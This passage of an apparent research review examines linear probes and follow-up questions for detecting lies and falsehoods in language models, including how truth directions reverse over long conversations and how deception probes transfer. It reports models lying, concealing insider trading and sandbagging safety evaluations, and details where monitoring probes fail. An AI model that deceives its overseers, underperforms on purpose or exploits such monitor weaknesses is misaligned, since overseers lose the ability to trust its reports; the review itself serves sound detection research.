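The results fit the attention explanation, but neither comparison measures attention. The question about truth may help because it makes the model prepare a verdict at the last token, as the question "Is the following correct?" seems to do. Letter counting isn't a clean control because it may also restore some of the lost attention, since the model has to draw on the whole conversation, including the false claim, to count its letters. A closing phrase unrelated to the conversation would be a better test of standardisation alone. Preventing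 the last token from attending to the false claim would test the attention explanation directly.

### Training on the answer to "Did you lie?"

Follow-up questions can also detect lies without access to activations. Pacchiardi and colleagues asked models a fixed list of unrelated yes-no questions after a suspected lie and trained a logistic regression on the answers. They trained this detector on GPT-3.5's lies about facts, and it also worked on other models and on lies in sales conversations.

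Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, combined a follow-up question with a probe. They told models to answer honestly, to lie and then confess, or to lie and then deny it, and asked them which country a famous city is in. Then they asked whether the model had lied in its last message and trained a probe on the activation at its "yes" or "no". The examples where models lied and denied it are essential to the training data because those models answer "no", as honest models do, so the probe can't rely on that word alone.

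Earlier researchers often added such a question only at test time and reused a probe trained without it. This effectively tests the probe in a new setting, because a truth direction can depend strongly on the prompt and the token. Cooney and colleagues also put the question in the training data, much as Ichmoukhamedov and Martens trained with their closing phrase.

The researchers compared this follow-up probe with one that averages its scores over the whole reply. Its training data were factual statements placed after instructions to be honest or deceptive. The tests used lies that models told because of a prompt, and lies from 13 models that the researchers had fine-tuned to hide something, such as a belief about the user's gender. In the table, balanced accuracy is the average of accuracy on lies and accuracy on honest replies, so chance is 0.5.

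| Probe | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, fine-tuned liars | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, fine-tuned liars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over the reply | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Answer to the follow-up question | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |

The follow-up question didn't help with the ordinary prompted lies. On the fine-tuned liars, both probes ranked the replies equally well, with the same AUROC, but balanced accuracy was 0.65 for the follow-up probe and 0.52 for the probe that averages over the reply. This difference came from the thresholds. Cooney and colleagues had set both so that the probes flagged 1% of ordinary chatbot replies, and the averaging probe's threshold didn't transfer well to the fine-tuned liars.

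The follow-up probe did outperform the other probe when the researchers prompted ordinary models with the instructions for hiding the user's gender instead of fine-tuning them. It reached a balanced accuracy of 0.85 and an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.93. The other probe's balanced accuracy was near chance, and its AUROC was well below its level on the other prompted lies.

### Monitoring a single conversation

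Thresholds are a problem for the closing-phrase method too. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens centred their test conversations by format and topic, but a monitor with only one conversation has no average to subtract. They acknowledge that their probe can't be used directly in that case and suggest estimating the right centre or training a separate threshold for each format. Bürger and colleagues' classifier needed no centring on the role-play dialogues, but these were all short and ended with the claim.

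In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) use a method that could avoid the problem. They add a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" to a transcript and insert the answer themselves, once as "Yes." and once as "No." They score both versions with a probe for falsehoods and subtract one score from the other. If the assistant's earlier reply was false, "Yes." is a false answer and "No." is a true one, and the reverse holds if the reply was honest.

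Suppose the conversation adds an amount b to both scores, the words "Yes" and "No" add fixed amounts m₁ and m₂, and the truth of the inserted answer adds or subtracts j:

s(Yes) = b + m₁ + j, s(No) = b + m₂ − j,

where j is positive if the earlier reply was false and negative if it was honest. The difference is then

s(Yes) − s(No) = 2j + (m₁ − m₂).

The conversation's contribution b cancels out, and m₁ − m₂ is the same for every conversation, so one threshold can work for all of them. Contrast-consistent search also pairs "Yes" with "No", but it needs averages over many questions, whereas this method compares two versions of a single conversation. This method works only to the extent that the conversation shifts both scores equally, and it can't correct the probe if the direction that separates true from false has changed. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained their probes on up to about 153,000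 labelled transcripts, most of which include a follow-up question, so their method still needs testing with a probe trained only on statements.

Ichmoukhamedov and Martens's results have limits besides centring. Both models have about 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may carry more information about earlier claims to the end of a conversation. The falsehoods are simple, and the researchers wrote the assistant's replies in advance. For convenience, they call any falsehood a lie, whether or not it is intended. Their experiments therefore measure how well probes classify statements in a transcript as true or false, which may differ from detecting lies that a model tells of its own accord.

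## Does a truth direction keep its meaning as a conversation goes on?

A probe that reads the last token of a transcript can miss earlier falsehoods. Reading the activation at the claim itself avoids this, but that activation also reflects everything before the claim, so the same sentence can score differently on the first turn and the tenth. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much scores can shift this way in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, working mainly with Gemma 3 27B, an open chat model from Google. They found that a direction that separated right answers from wrong ones at the start of a conversation could score wrong answers above right ones a few messages later.

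### Yes-no questions and the margin score

The researchers used two kinds of yes-no question. Generic questions should have the same answer in any conversation, for example "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" or "Are you a large language model?". Topic questions concern whatever the conversation is about, for example "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences). A language model drafted the questions and rewrote each one so that the opposite answer became correct. The researchers filtered out ambiguous questions by hand. "Yes" and "No" are therefore correct equally often, so a probe can't succeed by detecting which word is present.

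They put each question to the model as a user message, once with "Yes" as the assistant's reply and once with "No", and saved the activation at that word. This gives a score for both answers, including the one the model wouldn't have chosen. They trained a logistic regression on 90% of the generic questions to predict whether an answer is factual, and kept the other 10% for testing.

To summarise a set of questions, they used a margin score:

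margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)].

Here φ is the probe's score before σ turns it into a probability, a⁺ is the correct answer to question q, and a⁻ is the incorrect one. The table shows two example questions with invented scores. A denial of consciousness is treated as correct, as the researchers treat it.

| Question | Correct answer | Before the conversation | After the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
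| Do you experience qualia? | No | 2 − (−1) = 3 | −3 − 1 = −4 |
| Do you lack subjective experiences? | Yes | 1.5 − (−0.5) = 2 | 0 − (−1) = 1 |
| Margin | | 5 | −3 |

The margin has become negative, although the probe still ranks the answers to the second question correctly. A negative margin therefore means that the set is reversed on balance, though some questions may be unchanged. It can't come from a misplaced threshold, because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the margin. The margin is a sum, so it also grows with the number of questions, which makes its size hard to compare between sets.

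### Opposite day

The probe was trained on questions with no conversation before them and first tested within a short scripted conversation. The user announces that it is opposite day and asks for reversed answers. The assistant then answers two sample questions, stating that the Fortune 500 companies are all based in Antarctica and that the Earth is larger than the Sun. After the announcement, the probe separated right from wrong answers much less clearly, and after the two examples it ranked the wrong answers above the right ones. A direction trained on ethical questions also reversed. Both reversals appeared in Qwen3 14B too, with more noise.

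Lampinen and colleagues suspected that this direction represented the answer expected in context, which normally matches the truth because developers train chat models to answer factually. They therefore added opposite-day versions of the generic questions to the training data, still labelled by what is true. The new direction has to score "No" above "Yes" on whether sound travels through a vacuum, whether or not it is opposite day. They used this more robust direction in their later experiments.

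### Consciousness and chakras

The researchers replayed two conversations to Gemma as if it had taken part in them. One was a published conversation with another model about whether that model was conscious. In the other, written by a language model, the assistant explains the spiritual power of chakras (energy centres in the body, according to some Indian traditions) and ends up describing itself as a god.

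In both conversations, the margin for topic questions became negative, while the margin for generic questions stayed roughly the same. The generic margin was stable partly because the researchers chose a layer where the probe classified generic questions well inside these conversations. The reversal on topic questions is harder to attribute to the choice of layer, because it appeared as soon as factual answers became reliably readable, around layers 24 to 26, and remained fairly consistent in later layers. It also appeared with the original direction, which was trained without opposite-day data.

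The chakras result is easier to interpret than the one on consciousness, because nobody knows for certain whether "No" is the true answer to every question about a model's consciousness. On those questions, a negative margin is better evidence of a departure from the model's usual answer than of a departure from the truth.

Several variations help to show what drives the reversal:

- **Gemma's own replies.** The researchers repeated the user's side of the consciousness conversation and let Gemma write the replies. The margins changed in much the same way as in the replay.
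- **Two sides of an argument.** In a scripted debate between two copies of a model, one claims to be conscious and the other denies it. After a few turns, the margin swung back and forth with each change of speaker.
- **A correction.** At the end of the chakras conversation, the researchers added an exchange in which the user reveals an evaluation and the assistant criticises its earlier replies. The margin for chakra questions moved substantially back towards the correct answers but stayed below zero. The margin for generic questions unexpectedly shrank.
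- **Fiction.** When the assistant wrote a story about a civilisation inside the Sun at the user's request, the margin hardly changed. A story about a conscious language model with Gemma's name moved it somewhat more, but much less than the conversations did.

The effect also varied with model size. Gemma 3 12B showed similar but somewhat weaker reversals, and the 4B model showed little reliable change, perhaps because it is worse at using a long context. Qwen3 14B could not be used in the later tests because it answered only 52.2% of the consciousness questions correctly even with no conversation before them, which left no reliable baseline for measuring change.

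Contrast-consistent search, which needs no labels, gave less stable directions. The researchers ran it 100 times and kept the 70 runs that classified at least 90% of held-out generic questions correctly with no preceding conversation. After a conversation, many of these directions did worse than chance even on generic questions.

Steering, which means adding a direction to the activations to change the output, was also unreliable. The researchers trained a direction at the token before the answer to predict whether "Yes" was correct. Adding it pushed Gemma towards "Yes" with no conversation and after the consciousness conversation, but towards "No" after the chakras conversation. A test that used only the consciousness conversation would have missed this reversal.

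### What Gemma answered

The model's own answers changed along with the probe scores. The table shows the percentage that were correct.

| Questions | No conversation | Opposite day | Consciousness conversation | Chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
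| Chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

In the two long conversations, the probe and the model's answers agree closely. The probe's margin and the model's accuracy both hold on general facts, but both are lost on topic questions. The probe would therefore have given no warning to someone monitoring Gemma during the chakras conversation, because it scored the model's false answers as factual when every answer was wrong. On opposite day, the probe and the answers disagree. The model answers almost all general questions wrongly, but the sturdier direction still ranks the true answers higher.

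The reversal has three possible explanations, each with different predictions. If Gemma's belief changed, the change should outlast the conversation that caused it, and the model should defend the new claim and reason from it. If Gemma is playing a role, the scores should follow whichever character is speaking. If the probe has always tracked the answer expected in context, the scores should follow that answer even when the speaker knows it is false.

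### Did the belief change?

A model's belief could change if it treats earlier messages as evidence. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, tested whether probe scores respond to such evidence. One of their questions is when New York has its shortest period of daylight. The prompt gives two premises, that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December falls in its winter, followed by a proposed answer. They trained probes on proposed answers without premises, then tested them on answers with premises.

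In Llama-2-7B, a logistic regression probe at layer 16 gave an average probability of 0.78 to answers that the premises supported and 0.24 to answers that they contradicted. When the prompt described the same premises as incorrect, the averages moved closer together, to 0.59 and 0.41. A probe should respond to relevant premises, but premises from unrelated questions moved this one about 0.9 times as much as relevant ones, and strings of random characters moved it slightly more than relevant ones. Training the probe with premises present reduced the effects of unrelated premises and random characters to roughly half the effect of relevant premises.

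Schouten and colleagues showed that the scores of earlier sentences affect those of later ones. When they moved the activations of the premises in Llama-2-13B towards "false" along the truth direction, the probability of the answers those premises supported fell by up to about ten percentage points. They also compared OLMo-7B with and without instruction tuning. In its later layers, the tuned version depended more on whether the text affirmed or denied a premise, which suggests that chat models tend to take earlier assertions at face value. The assistant's claims about chakras could act as premises in the same way. A general disturbance from extra text is a less likely cause, because it should have moved the scores of the generic questions too.

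In the debate between the two copies, the scores reversed each time the speaker changed, which counts against a lasting change of belief. The partial recovery after the correction also counts against it. A replay works as well as Gemma's own replies, but this is weaker evidence because a persuasive text could in principle change a belief no matter who wrote it.

Lampinen and colleagues did not test whether Gemma would defend its new answers or reason from them. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, ran such tests on Llama-3.3-70B, using 15 personas from history, including Darwin. They scored falsehoods that people of the time believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves", on a scale where the average false statement is 0 and the average true one is 1. Fine-tuning the model on 300 answers in character raised these scores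 by only 0.05. When challenged with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", the model defended only 14% of the falsehoods. Personas set only by a prompt also changed the model's output far more than its scores.

Other kinds of training changed the model more deeply. Training on bad medical advice, which made the model broadly misaligned, raised the probe scores of statements that denied or endorsed historical atrocities by 0.28. When challenged, the model defended 56% of the falsehoods in a wider set. A more intensive form of character training raised the scores of the persona's beliefs by 0.12, and the model defended 62% of them. Behaviour and probe scores therefore don't always change together, and a convincing performance alone is poor evidence that a belief has changed.

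It is unclear why role-play reversed the scores in Gemma when it hardly moved them in Llama. Sturgeon and colleagues placed the statements in the user's message, where a statement need not express the persona's view, but they report that moving the statements to the assistant's message made no significant difference. The two studies also differ in their models, question formats and conversation lengths, any of which could explain the different results.

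### The expected answer

The expected-answer explanation fits the first opposite-day result well. Jayabahu reproduced the same kind of reversal in a game where the prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should report the bit truthfully to an ally and give the opposite value to a rival. With an ally, the true answer and the prescribed answer are always the same, so the labels can't determine which one a probe learns. Jayabahu calls this "perfect aliasing".

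In a version of Gemma-2-9B that had learned the game through rewards, a probe trained only on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 with rivals. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations, but it had about twice as many training examples. It may also only be reading a copy of the bit from the prompt, so the game provides little evidence about facts that a model has stored. Still, the result shows that a probe's scores can reverse almost completely while the truth remains readable along another direction.

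Adding opposite-day examples to the training data rules out the simplest version of this explanation. Let e be +1 if the context calls for an answer and −1 if it doesn't, and let d be +1 on an ordinary day and −1 on opposite day. An answer is true exactly when e·d is +1. A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of features, and no weighted sum of e and d matches the sign of e·d in all four cases. Jayabahu makes this argument about allies and rivals. The sturdier direction gets all four cases mostly right on held-out questions, so the activations must contain more than the expected answer and a signal for opposite day.

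Experiments with deceptive instructions could in principle show whether the truth direction persists. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) asked models to judge statements as true or false under neutral, honest or deceptive prompts. On simple affirmative statements, the deceptive prompt cut Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 97% to 10% and Gemma-2-9B's from 98% to 16%. Linear probes at the token before the answer could predict whether the model would answer "True" or "False" under all three prompts, most accurately around layer 14 in Llama and layer 21 in Gemma. The researchers infer that the factual signal remains and that later layers switch the output.

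They trained a separate probe for each prompt. A model that follows the deceptive instruction says "False" exactly when the statement is true, so a probe for the output and a probe for the truth would be equally accurate, with opposite signs. High accuracy under every prompt therefore shows that something related to truth is readable each time, but not whether the direction stayed the same, turned or reversed. Applying the probe from the neutral prompt unchanged to the deceptive one, as Lampinen and colleagues did with opposite day, would show which of these happened.

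Long and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders, networks that express each activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. In Llama, the average features under honest and deceptive prompts diverged most between layers 10 and 16, while those under honest and neutral prompts stayed close together. These averages pool true and false statements, so the divergence could be a signal that the model has been told to deceive. Such a signal would shift all the activations without reversing the truth direction.

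Repetition might also raise a probe's score. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, trained a probe for answer correctness on models' first answers to short questions and applied it unchanged after the user's next message. Qwen2.5-7B gave 81 wrong answers that stayed wrong when the user simply asked again, and the probe's score rose on 79 of the 80 distinct questions. The score also rose when the user supplied the correct answer and the model adopted it. On this model, the score seems to rise for whichever answer the model settles on, true or not. In four of the other models, the pattern didn't hold on questions left out of the probe's training. If something similar happens in Gemma, an assistant that keeps repeating its claims about chakras could raise their scores without any new evidence.

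### The speaker's point of view

Lampinen and colleagues favour the role-play explanation, and the debate is their best evidence for it. The weak effect of stories also fits this explanation, because an assistant that writes fiction on request is still an assistant and doesn't have to hold its characters' views. But in most of these experiments a role also determines the expected answer, so the two explanations predict the same result. Their predictions differ mainly on opposite day, when the speaker knows the truth and says the opposite as part of a game.

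This difference suggests that the sturdier direction may represent what the current speaker takes to be true. In all of the direction's training data, the assistant appears to hold the ordinary, correct view of the facts, even when it gives reversed answers. The labels therefore separate truth from the expected answer, but not from the speaker's view. A direction that follows the speaker's view would not reverse on opposite day but would reverse in the chakras conversation, where the assistant seems to mean what it says, and this is what happened in the experiments. Role-play is therefore the best of the three explanations for the later results, though the expected answer remains a good explanation of the original opposite-day reversal.

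Von Klinski and colleagues directly tested whether probes follow a character's belief, also using Gemma 3 27B. One of their prompts tells the model to play Nora, who privately thinks that 7 × 6 is 13, but leaves the model free to agree or disagree with her. On such examples, a probe trained on affirmative and negated statements in chat format had an AUROC of 0.000, meaning that it scored every false answer above every true one. A probe trained on the same statements without the chat format, and read at the last token of the text, had an AUROC of 0.906, so the result depends on how the probe is trained and read.

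They then added training examples in which an instruction forces the wrong answer, such as "always answer with No" before a question whose answer is yes. As with opposite day, the labels still matched the facts. The new probe scored 0.999 on the Nora test. It also scored 0.900 when true and false answers followed the same persona prompt, but this score fell to 0.693 when the persona was a wizard from the Harry Potter books.

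Although the new training examples closely resemble the opposite-day examples, this probe mostly withstood role-play and Lampinen and colleagues' sturdier direction did not. One possible reason is that a short system prompt sets up a role less thoroughly than many messages in character. The probes also differ in their training questions and in the token they read. Von Klinski and colleagues used only single-turn conversations and leave gradual drift over longer ones to future work, so nobody has yet tried their probe on a conversation like the one about chakras.

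## Do probes trained on human-written text work on what the model itself writes?

People wrote most of the statements used to train truth probes, but a monitor has to judge text that a model writes. Researchers call text on-policy if the model being probed generated it, and off-policy if a person or another model did. Authorship made little difference in Lampinen and colleagues' consciousness conversation, where Gemma's own replies moved the probe's margins much as a replay did. The evidence is more mixed for factual errors and lies.

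### How a model's own text differs

A language model computes the same activations for a reply it has just written as for the same reply pasted in after the same prompt. CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2023), in *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, note that researchers can therefore recover the activations later by feeding the text back in. Whether a human or the model wrote the text affects a probe's results only by changing which sentences the probe is applied to and what comes before them.

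A model mostly writes text to which it assigns high probability, so its errors tend to be plausible. The false statements usually used to train probes tend to be less plausible. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "The zebra uses flying for locomotion", from a widely used set of true and false statements. A probe trained on such sentences can do well partly by detecting unlikely combinations of words. Doing so is little help with a wrong date or surname that fits the sentence.

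*The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023), which introduced that set, suggests three reasons why models write falsehoods. A model commits to one token at a time, and after "Pluto is the smallest" there are few true ways to finish the sentence. The probability of a true answer may also be split among many wordings, leaving a false answer more likely than any one of them. And models usually pick each token at random according to its probability, so they sometimes pick a bad one. In all three cases, the model may have the information to recognise the finished sentence as false. But a model may also start a sentence that needs a fact it never learned, such as the population of a small Moroccan town. A probe might then detect that the model is guessing, but not whether the guess is right.

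Lies raise a further problem, because a model can start preparing one before it writes anything. In *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025), researchers told Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to lie about the capital of Australia and checked which word each layer favoured at each token. The lie was already partly formed at the markers between the user's question and the reply. If a researcher pastes a false answer after an ordinary question, the model has no reason to prepare a lie at those markers. The training data for a probe built on pasted lies may therefore lack this preparation. The probe may also learn to detect the mismatch between the answer the model predicted and the pasted one, a signal that would be weaker or absent when the model generates the lie itself.

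### An early test on sentences from OPT-6.7B

Azaria and Mitchell trained their neural network on 6,084 statements, such as "Oranjestad is a city in Aruba", about six topics. They made most of the statements by filling in templates from tables of facts. To get text written by the model itself, they gave OPT-6.7B a true statement that was not in this set and let it write the next sentence. Three people checked the results on the web, which left 245 sentences that made factual claims, 48.6% of them true.

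The table compares the network's accuracy on template statements about a topic left out of training with its results on OPT's own sentences.

| Layer (of 32) | Template statements, accuracy | OPT's sentences, accuracy | OPT's sentences, AUROC | OPT's sentences, accuracy with a new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| 20 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| 24 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
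| 28 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| 32 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.71 |

Much of the loss comes from the threshold. The network classified about 70% of OPT's sentences as true, although fewer than half were. Azaria and Mitchell then used 30% of the sentences to choose a better threshold. At layer 28, the threshold rose from 0.5 to 0.88, and accuracy on the remaining sentences rose to 0.71. They suspect that the network classifies any plausible sentence as true. Adjusting the threshold this way requires labelled examples of the model's own text, but only about 70.

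The best layer also changed, from layer 20 on the templates to layer 28 on OPT's own sentences. Azaria and Mitchell say they have no good guess why. With only 245 sentences, each accuracy has a standard error of about three percentage points, so the ranking of the later layers is uncertain.

Some of the labels are also debatable. All three people marked "Lima gets an average of 1 hour of sunshine per day" as false, but Azaria and Mitchell point out that it is true in winter. Models writing freely often produce sentences like this, which templates rarely do. The same kind of network trained on the representations of BERT, an older language model that only reads the text, had an AUROC of 0.60. Wording alone therefore accounts for some of the signal, but not most of it.

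### Falsehoods that the model finds plausible

After closely reproducing these results, Servedio and colleagues separated two changes that Azaria and Mitchell had combined in their test. They first made the false statements more plausible while keeping the templates, then used sentences that the model wrote.

For the first step, they took a true statement such as "Tantalum has the symbol Ta" and put every other symbol in the table in place of "Ta". They measured the perplexity of each version, which is low when the model finds the text likely. If the true version was not among the 10% with the lowest perplexity, they assumed that the model didn't know the fact and dropped it. Otherwise they kept the false versions whose perplexity was less than 1.1 times that of the true one, and drew one at random with probability

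P(c) = e^(−n(c)) / Σ e^(−n(c′)),

where n(c) is the perplexity of version c rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and the sum covers all the remaining versions. (They also limited the draw to the most plausible ones.) The original set had paired tantalum with "Cs", the symbol for caesium. The new procedure chose "Tm", which at least starts with the right letter.

In the second step, each model answered trivia questions in full sentences, ten times per question, and GPT-4o mini graded the answers. The researchers kept only the questions that the model got right about half the time. For one question, Llama-2-7B wrote both "Guinevere was married to Arthur" and "Lancelot was married to Guinevere".

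The table shows accuracy at the layer that worked best on the old templates (layer 16 for Llama-2-7B and layer 20 for OPT-6.7B). The template rows are averages over the five topics that the old and new sets share. The network was never trained on the topic or quiz it was tested on.

| Test sentences | Training sentences | Llama-2-7B | OPT-6.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old templates | Old templates | 0.83 | 0.72 |
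| Plausible templates | Old templates | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Plausible templates | Plausible templates | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| The model's trivia answers | The model's trivia answers | 0.59 | 0.58 |

Accuracy fell by 0.07 to 0.09 when the falsehoods were made plausible. The true effect may be larger, because the new set also leaves out facts that the model seemed not to know, which should have made the task easier. The drop varied by topic. In Llama-2-7B, accuracy hardly changed on cities (from 0.92 to 0.89) but fell from 0.79 to 0.58 on animals, though the new set has only 116 sentences about animals.

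On the trivia answers, accuracy is close to chance even for a network trained on the same kind of text. OPT's network did about as well after training on the old templates (0.57) as after training on OPT's own answers (0.58). If we split OPT's drop as we did for the English and Urdu answers, nearly all of it comes from the harder task rather than from training in another setting. Results were similar for sentences generated from TruthfulQA, where accuracy was within about 0.07 of chance whichever set the network was trained on.

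The task is probably hard largely because of how the questions were selected. If a model always got half of its questions right and the other half wrong, a detector that only recognised hard questions would classify every answer correctly without considering the answer. Servedio and colleagues' selection removes this shortcut, because every question they kept has about as many right answers as wrong ones. It also leaves only questions that the model answers inconsistently. The network gave "Roquefort cheese is made from sheep's milk" a probability of 0.79 and the same sentence with "cow's milk" 0.85. If the model partly represents both statements as true, its internal state may contain little that a detector could use to tell them apart.

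This makes Servedio and colleagues' result compatible with the much better one Orgad and colleagues got on ordinary trivia. Servedio and colleagues also read the last token of the sentence instead of the answer, which may have made their probes less accurate. Both of their models were old and small by 2025, and they acknowledge that larger ones might do better.

### Edited errors and natural errors

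CH-Wang and colleagues found a clearer failure of transfer. They studied three tasks in which the model has to stick to a source: summarising a news article, replying in a dialogue using a given fact, and describing a restaurant from a list of attributes. They counted anything the source doesn't support as a hallucination, even if it is true, so their labels don't mark whether a statement is true or an answer is correct.

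They collected two kinds of errors. The natural ones came from Llama-2-13B's own responses, in which annotators marked the unsupported words. The artificial ones came from editing human-written responses or their sources so that the two no longer matched. For summaries, they used an existing dataset in which people had changed the summary. For the other two tasks, they changed the source instead, for example by deleting "pub" from the attributes of a place that the description calls a pub.

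Probes detected errors well when trained and tested on the same kind of data, but those trained on the edited errors transferred poorly to the natural ones. Authorship could explain this, but so could the types of error. The editors worked through a list of types, such as a wrong name or a wrong time, and the model's own errors need not follow that list. The probes also reached 95% of their best performance by layer 4, which suggests that they relied partly on fairly simple features of the text, the kind most likely to differ between an editor's errors and a model's.

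### Text from another model

Probes transfer much better when the off-policy text comes from another language model. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) asked five models for long, detailed answers about subjects such as court cases and biographies. They used Claude 4 Sonnet with web search to check each name, date and citation in the answers, then trained a detector for each model to flag the fabricated ones.

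When a detector was applied to another model's answers, its AUROC was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on its own model's answers. Training on another model's answers also made little difference. The AUROC of a detector for Mistral-Small-24B differed by at most 0.02 when it was trained on answers from Llama-3.1-8B instead of Mistral's own. Linear probes trained on short trivia answers fell about 0.10 behind when Obeso and colleagues tested them on long answers, so changing the answer format reduced performance more than changing which model wrote the answers.

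In the tests between models, Obeso and colleagues also trained small additions to the model's weights, so their detectors were not plain linear probes. Their labels were also noisy. In a check with planted errors, the labelling procedure found 81% of the errors and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged names and details. Neither problem would obviously favour transfer between models.

Larger models made better detectors, and every detector did better on answers from smaller models. Obeso and colleagues suggest that a large model's answers may contain correct facts that a small detector has never learned and so can't confirm. If so, testing a detector on a stronger model's text introduces a gap in knowledge as well as a change of author.

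*Grounding Probes* (2026) uses a probe on one observer model to check responses from six other models against a source. The probe doesn't need access to the weights of the models that wrote the responses, and its AUROC averaged 0.857 across the six. However, its training data included text from all six, so this average doesn't measure how well it would work on a new model's responses.

These results fit those on edited errors if the important difference is between natural and artificial errors. Two chat models trained on similar data probably invent similar court cases and citations, which differ from the errors a person creates by swapping one attribute for another.

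### Deception probes trained on scripted statements

Researchers have a stronger reason to use off-policy text when studying deception, because they can't easily collect lies that a model chose to tell. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained a probe on scripted statements and tested it on lies that Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct told in more realistic situations, including ones where it concealed insider trading or deliberately underperformed on a safety evaluation (sandbagging).

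Their training method uses pairs of instructions. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, who built on it, describe the steps:

1. Write two system prompts, one telling the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world and one telling it to pretend to be a deceptive person.
2. Paste the same factual statement after both prompts as the assistant's reply, for example one that begins "The blue whale is the".
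3. Save the activations at every token of the reply except the last five.
4. Train a logistic regression to predict which prompt came first.

Leaving out the last five tokens usually removes the words that determine whether the statement is true. The reply is the same under both prompts, so the probe has to detect the effect of the instruction. Its labels therefore mark whether the model was told to deceive, not whether the statement is true or whether the model actually lied.

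This probe transferred very well to Llama's own lies. It separated honest from deceptive replies with an AUROC between 0.96 and 0.999 across the test sets. With a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat replies, it caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive ones. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues still consider this insufficient as a robust defence. One reason is the number of false alarms when deception is rare. If one reply in a thousand is deceptive, the probe would catch about 97 of the 100 deceptive replies in every 100,000, but it would also raise about 1,000 false alarms.

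The rate of false alarms also depends on what the honest replies are about. *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Apollo Research's summary of its own study, reports that the probe gave much lower scores to chat replies unrelated to deception. The probe also sometimes fired when the model honestly confessed to an earlier deception. It may therefore partly detect text about deception rather than deceptive text. If so, a threshold that flags 1% of ordinary chat replies would flag a larger share of honest replies in a conversation about fraud.

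Apollo Research also gave the transcripts to GPT-4o and asked it whether Llama had been deceptive. GPT-4o did about as well as the best probes, so the lies in these tests were mostly visible in the text. The tests therefore don't show whether the probe would detect a lie that a careful reader would miss.

### Other models and other lies

A re-test in August 2026 gave much weaker results on five smaller models, three Llama and two Gemma, with 1 to 9 billion parameters. It used three of Apollo Research's datasets, on role-play, insider trading and sandbagging. Probes trained and tested on the same dataset had a mean AUROC between 0.88 and 0.91, depending on the model. Probes trained on one dataset and tested on another had a mean AUROC of 0.468 across 30 tests.

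The worst results came from probes trained on role-play and tested on sandbagging. They scored between 0.157 and 0.273 in all five models, so they consistently ranked the deceptive answers as more honest. The overall mean combines this reversal with 25 other results that average about 0.52, close to chance.

These numbers don't contradict those of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, because nearly everything differs between the two tests:

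| | Original test | Re-test |
|---|---|---|
| Models probed | Llama-3.3-70B | Five models with 1 to 9 billion parameters |
| Training data | Pairs of instructions with the same statement | One of the three deception datasets |
| Author of the test replies | The model being probed | Llama-3.3-70B |

The last row is the most relevant to authorship because the small models only read what a larger model had written. Even in the smallest, with 1 billion parameters, a probe trained on the sandbagging dataset separated sandbagged from honest answers almost perfectly. The probe must have detected something in the transcripts rather than any deception by the small model itself, possibly a feature of the prompts or the answer format. Sandbagging answers are multiple-choice and role-play replies are free text, so a feature that marks deception in one may mean something else in the other.

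Natarajan and colleagues trained a probe on Gemma 2 9B with the default pair of instructions and tested it on ten sets of replies that Gemma had written itself. The AUROC averaged 0.689 and ranged from 0.374 to 0.984. Probes trained on part of a test set reached at least 0.993 on the rest of it in nine of the ten sets. The activations therefore contained features that separated honest from deceptive replies, but the default probe's direction was often wrong for detecting them.

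They also trained 2,000 probes with different prompts, statements, layers and tokens to see which choice mattered. The system prompts explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, while the topic and form of the scripted statements explained only 2.5%. The figures for Llama-3.3-70B were similar (71.0% and 4.5%). They then wrote prompts for particular kinds of deception, such as concealment, bluffing or giving in to pressure. The table compares the default probe with the best of these targeted probes on half of the test sets.

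| Test set | Default probe | Best targeted probe |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing a user, from Liars' Bench | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| Writing disinformation, from MASK | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| Repeating a lie when challenged, from MASK | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Sandbagging | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| Lying about known facts under pressure, from MASK | 0.374 | 0.697 |

The default probe does best where the prompt openly tells the model to lie, as the probe's training prompts do. It does worst where the model has a role that calls for lying, such as a company spokesperson. In one example, Gemma plays a Boeing spokesperson and truthfully answers a question about the 737 MAX, but the probe flags the answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe treats the truth as deceptive when the role requires a lie, which would explain an AUROC below 0.5.

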